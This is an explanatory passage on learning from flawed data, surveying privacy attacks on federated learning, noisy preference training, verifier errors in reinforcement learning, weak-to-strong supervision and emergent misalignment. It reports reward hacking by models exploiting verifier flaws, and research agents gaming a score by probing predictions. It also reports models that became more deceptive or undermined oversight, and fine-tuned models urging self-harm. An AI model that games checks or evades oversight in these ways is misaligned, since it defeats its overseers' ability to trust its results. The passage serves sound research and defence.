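Averaging over several photographs makes this harder. Suppose the batch also contains a photograph of a healthy eye, with g = 0.1 and a pixel value of 0.8. The summed gradients are −0.37 and −0.8, and their ratio is 0.46, which matches neither photograph's pixel value.

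With deeper networks, attackers usually have to search for the client's image, a method known as gradient inversion. They start with a random image, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the image until that gradient resembles the one the client sent. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have since extended such attacks to large batches, to leaks that build up over several rounds, and to text from language models.

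### How realistic is reconstruction?

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested the search-based attack on modern image networks in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. The attacker in their tests is a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the updates, and they even gave it the correct labels. They conclude that reconstructing images this way "appears improbable" in modern, well-optimised systems, even when the update comes from a single image.

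*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports a much more worrying result from a different attack. The attack solves for the images directly, using ideas from codes that recover lost data, in which each recovered piece helps to isolate the next. An attacker who watched training without tampering with it recovered 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, along with their labels.

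Both results can be true, because they concern different attacks. Valadi and colleagues left out direct solutions, partly because these usually required the server to tamper with the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack needs no such tampering, so the earlier finding does not give hospitals a general guarantee.

However, the new attack assumes that each client sends the gradient from a single batch. In the earlier federated averaging example, the largest hospital made 500 local updates before sending anything, so the server would see only their combined effect. That should make reconstruction harder, although Valadi and colleagues note that others have recovered data from updates covering several passes.

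Attackers may also have outside knowledge. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) trains a generative model to turn gradients into images, and reports that the model still works when the gradients are inaccurate or the data differ from its training data. The attacker must be able to put data into one compromised client. In medicine, the reconstructed images need to be checked for details specific to the real ones, because a generative model can produce a convincing eye that belongs to no patient.

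Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot that was affected by uncertainty about these risks. Two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model's parameters might expose sensitive information to the other participant, and the providers did not extend the project. The authority now views federated learning more favourably, provided that organisers assess the risks properly.

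### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any of them. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes a version in which pairs of clients exchange random masks. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, already multiplied by their weights. A and B agree on the random number 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 2. In each pair, the first hospital adds the number and the second subtracts it:

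| | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | +7 + 4 | 11.30 |
| B | 0.40 | −7 + 2 | −4.60 |
| C | 0.10 | −4 − 2 | −5.90 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct total. Real systems use much larger random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a masked value reveals nothing about the update. They also need a way to recover if a client loses its connection, because its masks would no longer cancel.

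The protection is weaker in a small federation. Hospital A knows its own update, so it can subtract 0.30 from the total and learn that B and C together contributed 0.50. If A and B cooperate, they can work out C's update exactly. With two participants, as in the Swedish pilot, each can work out the other's update from the total. Secure aggregation also doesn't limit what the total or the finished model reveals about a patient.

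### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one patient's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, training gives nearly the same range of results whether or not the patient took part. The δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's photograph was in the training data. After seeing the model, the attacker can be at most 58% sure if ε is 0.32, 73% sure if it is 1, and 95% sure if it is 3.

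A common way to achieve this during training is to change each gradient step:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each patient.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit down to that limit, which researchers call clipping.
3. Add the gradients together with random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Update the model with the noisy result.

Clipping limits how much one patient can change the model, and the noise hides the remaining effect. If the hospitals don't trust the server, they must add the noise before sending their updates or combine the noise with secure aggregation. They must also decide whether to protect one patient's record, as in the definition above, or to hide whether a whole hospital took part, which requires much more noise.

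### What privacy costs rare groups

Clipping and noise can both disadvantage rare groups. Suppose a model trained on the hospitals' 2,000 photographs, all correctly labelled, gives every eye the same probability of disease, g. The gradient for each eye is g − y, where y is 1 for a diseased eye and 0 for a healthy one. When g is at its correct value of 5%, the 100 diseased eyes contribute 100 × (−0.95) = −95 and the 1,900 healthy eyes contribute 1,900 × 0.05 = 95. The two contributions cancel, so g doesn't change.

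Now suppose the hospitals clip every gradient to a maximum size of 0.1. The diseased eyes contribute only −10, while the healthy ones still contribute 95. Training lowers the predicted probability until the two sides balance at about 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. A higher limit would avoid this distortion but require more noise.

Noise hides small groups more easily than large ones. If the clipping limit is 1 and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10, five patients with a rare form of the disease can contribute at most 5, which is too small to distinguish from the noise in any single step. Training for many steps can recover some of the signal, but each step weakens the privacy guarantee. This problem can't be fully avoided, because a model that depended strongly on one patient would violate the definition of differential privacy.

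The measured loss in performance varies a great deal. In Tusar and Sazid's tests, reducing ε from 16.5 to 0.32 lowered the average score over 13 classes from 0.654 to 0.623. This average drop is small, but it could come from one rare class losing 0.4 while the others stayed the same.

Differential privacy is not a dependable defence against backdoors either. In the same tests, attack success never fell below 73%. Chen and colleagues blocked every backdoor in a language model by adding noise with ε = 3, but the model then produced nonsense. One likely reason is that they trained about 16.8 million parameters. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of that number, so it was about 4,096 times as long as noise on a single parameter.

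### Hidden updates cannot be inspected

If the five hospitals in the earlier example, which sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −20, use secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, −15.8. This total shows that something is wrong, but the server can't use it to compute the median or identify the attacker. If the attacker had sent −2 instead, the total would have been 2.2, which might not look suspicious.

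Researchers often address either attacks or leaks, but not both. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) points out that robust aggregation usually needs access to nearly raw updates, which leaves clients exposed to privacy attacks. The probe for language models and FedSurrogate both have this problem.

Some methods avoid the conflict by testing only the combined model. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients test the shared model on their own data and report the loss. The server uses these reports to give each client a reputation, and selects those with the best reputations to take part in training. This could catch an attacker who makes the model worse for everyone, but probably not one who plants a backdoor. Ye and colleagues' repair also needs only the combined model, so a server could use it alongside secure aggregation.

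*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two other approaches. One computes the similarity between updates without decrypting them. The other borrows from group testing, in which a laboratory mixes several blood samples and tests the mixture. The server receives the totals for overlapping groups of clients and looks for a client whose groups all perform badly.

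Group testing would be a poor choice for three hospitals, because the server could work out each hospital's update from the totals for A and B, A and C, and B and C. In the earlier example, A's update is (0.70 + 0.40 − 0.50)/2 = 0.30.

Three hospitals that know one another can reasonably start with secure aggregation and many local updates per round, and add differential privacy if the loss of accuracy on diseased eyes is acceptable. Contracts and secured computers can make an attack less likely, and each hospital can test the combined model on its own expert-checked photographs before using it. An open federation of thousands of phones can't check who its participants are, so it has a stronger reason to inspect updates, preferably while they remain encrypted.

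## Training language models on flawed preferences and rewards

A photograph of an eye has a correct label, at least in principle, but much of what people want from a language model has no single correct answer. Suppose the hospitals also want a model that writes letters explaining screening results to patients. They have no correct letter to train it on, but a doctor can read two drafts and pick the better one. Developers train chatbots on large numbers of such comparisons. For mathematics and programming, they can often have a program check the model's answers instead. Raters and checking programs both make mistakes, and the damage depends heavily on whether they repeat the same ones.

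### How comparisons train a model

The usual method begins with a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, describe the standard assumption, which is that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

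If draft A scores 2 and draft B scores 1, A should win 73% of the time. Training uses cross-entropy, so the loss on this pair is 0.31 if the doctor picked A and 1.31 if the doctor picked B.

The language model then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version, the reference model. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. Errors in the comparisons can spread at this stage, because the reward model scores answers no rater has seen.

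Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It relies on a mathematical fact about the procedure above: the best possible language model π satisfies

r(answer) = β log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] + constant

Here π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two scores. That difference, the margin, becomes

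m = β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

and the DPO loss is −log σ(m). Suppose β is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of the chosen draft and halves that of the rejected one. The margin rises from 0 to 0.69, and the implied chance that a doctor prefers the chosen draft rises from 50% to 67%.

### Slips and disagreements

Suppose draft A wins 60% of its comparisons with draft B. Perhaps 40% of doctors prefer B because it gives more detail about the risks, or perhaps every doctor prefers A and 40% of the recorded choices are mistakes, such as clicks on the wrong button. The dataset looks the same in both cases. But if the doctors disagree, the margin should settle at log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and if they all agree, it should be as large as possible.

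Asking the same doctors again would help to separate mistakes from differences of opinion, since people tend to correct a mistake but stand by an opinion. One recorded choice per pair isn't enough to tell the two apart. Treating disagreement as error is risky, because error explained only a minority of the disputed chatbot comparisons mentioned earlier.

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it, as long as they flip fewer than half of the choices. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that the margin that minimises the DPO loss is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. If 90% of doctors prefer A and a fifth of the choices flip at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, so the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

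### How noisy are public preference datasets?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated noise rates for five public datasets. They ran Cleanlab, a program that implements confident learning, and divided the number of flagged examples by the total:

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
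| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These figures are the shares of examples that Cleanlab flagged, and Pan and colleagues do not report checking the flags by hand. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were really flipped, a model could learn almost nothing from them, since random labels would be wrong 50% of the time. More likely, Cleanlab's classifier could not predict people's choices and flagged many correct labels.

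The form of the labels may explain much of the gap between the datasets. For the three datasets with low rates, Pan and colleagues created the labels by splitting numerical ratings into high and low. If they also judged the answers in HH-RLHF and SHP one at a time, a good answer that lost to a better one would look mislabelled. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that usually 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. The hospitals should measure their own rate by asking doctors to compare a random sample of pairs again.

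### Deriving robust DPO

If a known share e of the choices is flipped at random, a corrected loss can cancel the effect of the flips on average. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives such a loss for DPO. The loss is the backward correction from the section on wrong labels, applied to pairs.

Let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the loss on the recorded choice, so ℓ(−m) is the loss on the opposite choice. The aim is a new loss L whose average over correct and flipped records equals the clean loss:

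(1 − e) L(m) + e L(−m) = ℓ(m)

Swapping the two answers gives a second equation:

(1 − e) L(−m) + e L(m) = ℓ(−m)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtract. L(−m) drops out, and L(m) is left with the factor (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e. Therefore

L(m) = [(1 − e) ℓ(m) − e ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

When e = 0.2, the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. For a pair with a margin of 1, the corrected loss is −0.02 if the record is right and 1.65 if it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the clean loss.

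As before, the negative weight lets the loss fall without limit. At e = 0.2 the corrected loss equals ℓ(m) − m/3, so training keeps increasing m even for pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

### When the flip rate depends on the prompt

Robust DPO uses one flip rate for every prompt. Suppose the average rate is 20%, but raters find some prompts much harder than others. Suppose also that every doctor who read carefully would prefer the same letter. If that letter wins a share s of the recorded comparisons, the correction changes its share to (s − 0.2)/0.6:

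| Prompt | Flip rate | Recorded share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 100% | 133% |
| Average | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Hard | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| Misleading | 70% | 30% | 17% |

A share of 133% is impossible, so the loss on easy prompts has no minimum. On hard prompts, the model stays too unsure. The misleading prompts are the most dangerous. If hurried doctors mostly pick a reassuring letter that misstates the result, the correction makes the model prefer that letter even more strongly.

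Several methods from 2026 try to deal with this. Wang and colleagues correct the model's prediction instead of its loss, much as forward correction does for classes:

loss = −log [(exp(m) + a) / (exp(m) + 1)], where a = e/(1 − e)

At e = 0.2 this loss always lies between 0 and 1.39, so one bad pair can do only limited damage. They prove that a single setting of e works for all prompts if it is at least as high as the flip rate on the worst prompt and below one half. They tested the loss by swapping choices at random in HH-RLHF conversations. The table shows how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the answers of a trained Llama 3.2 3B model to those of its starting version:

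| Choices swapped | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

Robust DPO does well here because the added flips are random, as it assumes. The proof behind the new loss also assumes that every pair has one right answer. If the hospitals set e to 0.4 to guard against slips, and 60% of doctors honestly prefer draft A, training treats the other doctors' preferences as slips, as if everyone preferred A.

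*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sets the loss separately for each pair, using the model's own margin. If the margin is well above its running average, the pair gets the ordinary DPO loss. If it is well below, the loss mostly reverses the recorded choice. In between, part of the loss pulls the margin towards zero, as for a tie. With 30% of the training choices swapped, the resulting model won 62% of comparisons on an 80-question test against a DPO model trained without swaps. The best rival method won 57%.

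The reversal weights are a poor guide to which pairs are wrong. With 5% of choices swapped, they made up 27% of the total. The tie weights rose with human disagreement, but only from 0.081 on pairs where raters were unanimous to 0.100 on pairs where most called a tie. Relying on the model's own margin also risks confirmation bias, which Cho and colleagues try to limit by starting with ordinary DPO.

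Pan and colleagues drop doubtful examples when they train a reward model. Their method uses optimal transport to match labels with predictions for answers of similar meaning, and leaves out the share that fits worst. With 20% of labels flipped, the reward model explained 31% of the variation in HelpSteer ratings, compared with 9% without the method and 28% with the best older method. The flip rates in these tests varied at most with the class of the label, so the results give little evidence of how the method handles noise that depends on the prompt.

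Qu and colleagues learn a weight for each pair so that the model's preferences stay the same when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. A model that always favours the longer response would pass that test. None of these methods can detect a mistake that most raters share, because it looks the same as a genuine preference.

### When a program checks the answers

For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's answer with an answer key, and for a programming task it can run tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a program, the verifier, in place of a reward model. The most common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

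advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

Verifiers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports both error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers, often because of their format, and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The answer key can also be wrong, and then even a perfect comparison with it gives the wrong reward.

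### Do wrong rewards work?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that errors in rewards might hardly matter for some models. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with correct answer keys raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points. Wrong answer keys raised it by 24.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewarding any answer in the required format by 13.8. These flawed rewards did not work on Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's explanation is that the training algorithm, GRPO, limits how far each update can change the model, and this limit can strengthen habits from earlier training even when the rewards carry no information.

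Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong answer keys and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers matched the key in a different notation. They used GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker and manual inspection to remove 16.4% of the examples, which left 12,769 problems. They found no errors in a final check of 100.

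A model trained on the cleaned set of wrong answers was 9.0% less accurate on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and 8.5% to 10.0% less accurate on other competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for format. It still beat its starting version when each had one attempt per problem, but did worse when each had several. Zhu and Kang therefore show that training on wrong answers helps much less than the original result suggested.

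The remaining gain probably comes from abilities the model already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen some of the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation for its own training data, which is not among the sources listed for the model. Memorised test problems can't be the full explanation anyway. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a different model with random rewards, using meaningless strings of text as questions. The results depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the prompt alone may bring out useful behaviour that training then reinforces.

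Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks and flipped the test results for a random share of the groups. The average score on 90 validation problems stayed within one point of the clean-training score (89.0%) at every noise rate up to 20%, and was two points below it at 30%. The score dropped sharply at noise rates of 40% and above.

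The intervals around these averages are wide. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it reflects only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong, which would fall well within that interval, so the two studies hardly conflict at low noise rates.

### Why the structure of the errors matters

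At higher rates, the difference has a simple explanation. When Plesner and colleagues flip a whole group, every reward r becomes 1 − r. The group's standard deviation stays the same and every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

where A is the advantage without noise. At p = 0.2 the model still gets 60% of the clean signal, at 0.4 it gets 20%, and at 0.5 nothing. The experiment also drew new flips each time a question came up, so a group that pushed the model the wrong way would usually push it the right way next time. (The formula ignores GRPO's limit on updates and a fixed penalty for badly formatted answers.)

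With a wrong answer key, training rewards the same wrong answer in every pass through the data. Suppose the right answer is 12 but the key has 15. Of eight attempts, two give 12, three give 15 and three give something else. The answers of 15 get an advantage of 1.29, and the rest, including the correct ones, get −0.77, so each pass makes 15 more common. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were especially easy to learn because they came from the model's own mistakes. Average rewards during training were 149% higher than with correct keys, so the training curve would have looked excellent.

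This also explains why noise corrections failed in Zhu and Kang's tests. They gave one method the true noise rate, but the rate doesn't show which questions have a wrong answer key. With half the keys wrong, every method they tried ended 3.1% to 7.3% below training on clean data.

Even random errors do more damage when they disturb comparisons within a group. If each of a group's eight programs has a separate 10% chance of being assigned the wrong result, 57% of groups contain at least one error, compared with 10% when the results of whole groups are flipped together. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, flipping each program's result separately lowered the final score from 88.4% to 86.3%, while flipping whole groups lowered it to 88.3%. Most of these experimental comparisons rest on only one or two training runs.

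The structure of the errors doesn't fully explain their effect. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used persistent wrong answers, but Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answer keys wrong. Llama began to lose accuracy at 50%. Part of the difference from Zhu and Kang arises because keeping a gain over the starting model is an easier standard than matching training on clean data. The rest may come from differences between the models, since those that fitted wrong answers fastest tended to be harmed most.

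### Errors that a model can exploit

A verifier that accepts certain wrong answers can do far more harm than you would expect from its error rate. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built systematic errors into a verifier for arithmetic problems. Rejecting some correct answers had much the same effect as random noise, but accepting some wrong ones could ruin the model. In one test, which Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

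The flaw has to be easy to find for the model to learn to exploit it. If the model already writes the trigger now and then, those answers earn rewards and become more common, which leads to more rewards. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. But similar failures occur without anyone planting a flaw. In another experiment in the survey, a language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that opened as if reasoning were about to follow. After training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

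### What to audit first

Developers should start by checking the answers that the verifier accepts, because training makes those answers more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, so someone has to check correctness independently. In the paper's experiments, auditing some of the answers was enough to reduce accepted errors while increasing the number of correct answers.

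Each audit should use a fresh sample of answers from the current model. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Auditors should also look for features shared by the wrong answers that the verifier accepts, such as a stock opening phrase or an empty response. A flaw that appears in 1% of answers today could appear in most of them after more training.

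The next step is to check the answer key, and a good place to look is among questions where most of the model's attempts agree with one another but not with the key. An expert can solve these without seeing either answer. This search misses wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes, so the expert should also solve a random sample of questions on which the model earns full rewards. Even a small number of corrections can help, since the gains on database queries came from correcting just 372 examples.

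For the patient letters, the hospitals could begin with 100 pairs in which doctors chose the more reassuring draft. A specialist with the patients' results can check whether each chosen draft is accurate. If many are inaccurate, no value of e will fix the data, and the hospitals should collect those comparisons again, this time showing the raters the results.

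## What language models learn from wrong or weak supervision

A specialist can check a letter to a patient against the test results, but no one could read a million lines of code from a more capable model and reliably judge whether they are safe. People would have to train such a model on judgements that are often wrong. In some experiments, a strong model trained this way does better than its supervisor. In others, training a model on wrong answers about one narrow subject makes it behave badly on unrelated ones.

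### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. Their largest model, GPT-4, is now old, but later studies still use the same design:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
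3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the highest accuracy the student could be expected to reach (the ceiling).

Unlike in self-training, the pseudo-labels come from a much weaker model, yet the student usually ends up more accurate than the teacher. The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

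A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than the teacher, and 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. In one test, the teacher was AlexNet, an early image network that classified 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the same network trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 41.5%. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate student. A smaller student had a PGR of 58% but an accuracy of only 60.7%, because it was also less accurate when trained on correct labels.

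Across 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered a median of about 25% of the gap when taught by the smallest teacher, and often more than half when taught by better ones. On chess puzzles, students taught by the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap.

Results were weakest on reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest to how developers train chatbots, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training from human feedback would probably work poorly for models that surpass people.

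On the language tasks, adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With two classes, this works like training on a blend of the teacher's label and the student's own answer. Suppose the teacher labels a statement "false", the student is 90% sure it is true, and the student's answer has a weight of 0.75. Ordinary training pushes the student's probability of "true" towards 0. With the extra term, the target is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so the student can keep its answer.

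The term preserves the student's mistakes too, a risk known as confirmation bias. It also assumes that the classes are about equally common, so the eye hospitals would have to adjust it.

### Would human errors be easier to copy?

A student can beat its teacher only if it doesn't learn all of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of these mistakes, even though a larger network could fit them more easily. This is probably because a small model's mistakes don't follow a pattern that a large model already represents well.

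Human mistakes may be different. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are good at predicting what a person would say. If hurried doctors tend to prefer reassuring letters, a capable model could learn to predict which letter the doctors would choose instead of judging whether a letter is accurate. Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves.

They also tested an extreme case in which every prompt included the teacher's verdict, making it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term. In another test, they gave students labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but barely improved on the teacher when they could reproduce its errors exactly.

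These tests show that success depends on how easy the supervisor's errors are to copy, but they don't measure how easy human errors are to copy. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise a strong model. The later studies below still use small models or simulated teachers, so the objection remains open.

Another concern is that GPT-4's training text probably contained people's answers to similar questions, which would make the right answers easier to bring out. The ImageNet experiment partly eases this concern, because its student models had learned from images without class labels.

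### Progress since 2023

Later work has identified conditions under which weak supervision fails. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that the student can be less accurate than its teacher when the data differ in distribution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is. It also warns against training for too long, which fits the 2023 results on reward modelling, where accuracy often peaked before the first pass through the data was complete if the teacher was much weaker than the student.

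More weak labels don't always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the student has more features to work with than the teacher. Under some conditions, the student improves on the teacher only if the number of weak labels is within a certain range. Under others, the student must be large enough to improve on the teacher, and extra labels then help.

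One practical advance is better filtering. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether its answer is correct. They then train the student only on the answers with the highest estimates. These are average accuracies on five sets of multiple-choice questions:

| | OLMo2, 1B teacher and 13B student | Qwen3, 0.6B teacher and 14B student |
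|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on filtered weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Filtering nearly closed the gap to training on correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's performance, and by that measure the OLMo2 student recovered 96% of the gap. The 2023 formula measures from the teacher's performance, which means the OLMo2 student had already recovered 81% of the gap before any training. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

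The filter also needs correct labels from a related task. Here it learned from a different set of multiple-choice questions, and it became less reliable when the task's format changed. It would be of little use on problems where no one can supply correct labels for a similar task.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The task was to predict preferences between chatbot answers, much like the reward modelling that went badly in 2023, but with much smaller models. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

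The figure of 0.97 is probably too optimistic, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed a single prediction and inferred the correct label from whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified the cheating they detected. On new tasks, the best method reached 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code.

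Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates the teacher's error rates separately for each example, much like the corrections for instance-dependent noise described earlier. It reached a PGR of 0.78 with the small models but gained only half a point at production scale, which could be chance. The researchers tested only one simple way of getting judgements from the large model, so a better version might still work.

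### Wrong answers that change other behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

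Training on incorrect advice can cause broad misalignment, as training on insecure code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote sets of 6,000 questions in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, each with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

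Flawed rewards can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, it became broadly misaligned. But models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

Wang and colleagues tested how many wrong answers it takes to misalign a model by mixing correct and incorrect examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with insecure code it took 75%. If the hospitals fine-tuned a model on 6,000 patient letters, 25% would be 1,500 letters with subtle errors. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of poisoned data, so 25% is not a safe limit.

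### The persona explanation

To find out why fine-tuning on bad health advice can lead a model to give crime tips, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into many features, each active for only some kinds of text. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found one that had become more active in all the misaligned models. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they call it the "toxic persona" feature.

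They also tested whether the feature causes the behaviour. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on wrong answers rewards any change that makes such answers more likely, including strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character. That character brings other behaviour with it, so the model also behaves differently on subjects that were never in the fine-tuning data.

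The feature could serve as an early warning, because it became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. But Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, and a developer looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have that advantage.

The signal may also be weaker in realistic training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that models fine-tuned on a single subject have unusually clear internal traces of it, and that mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of these traces.

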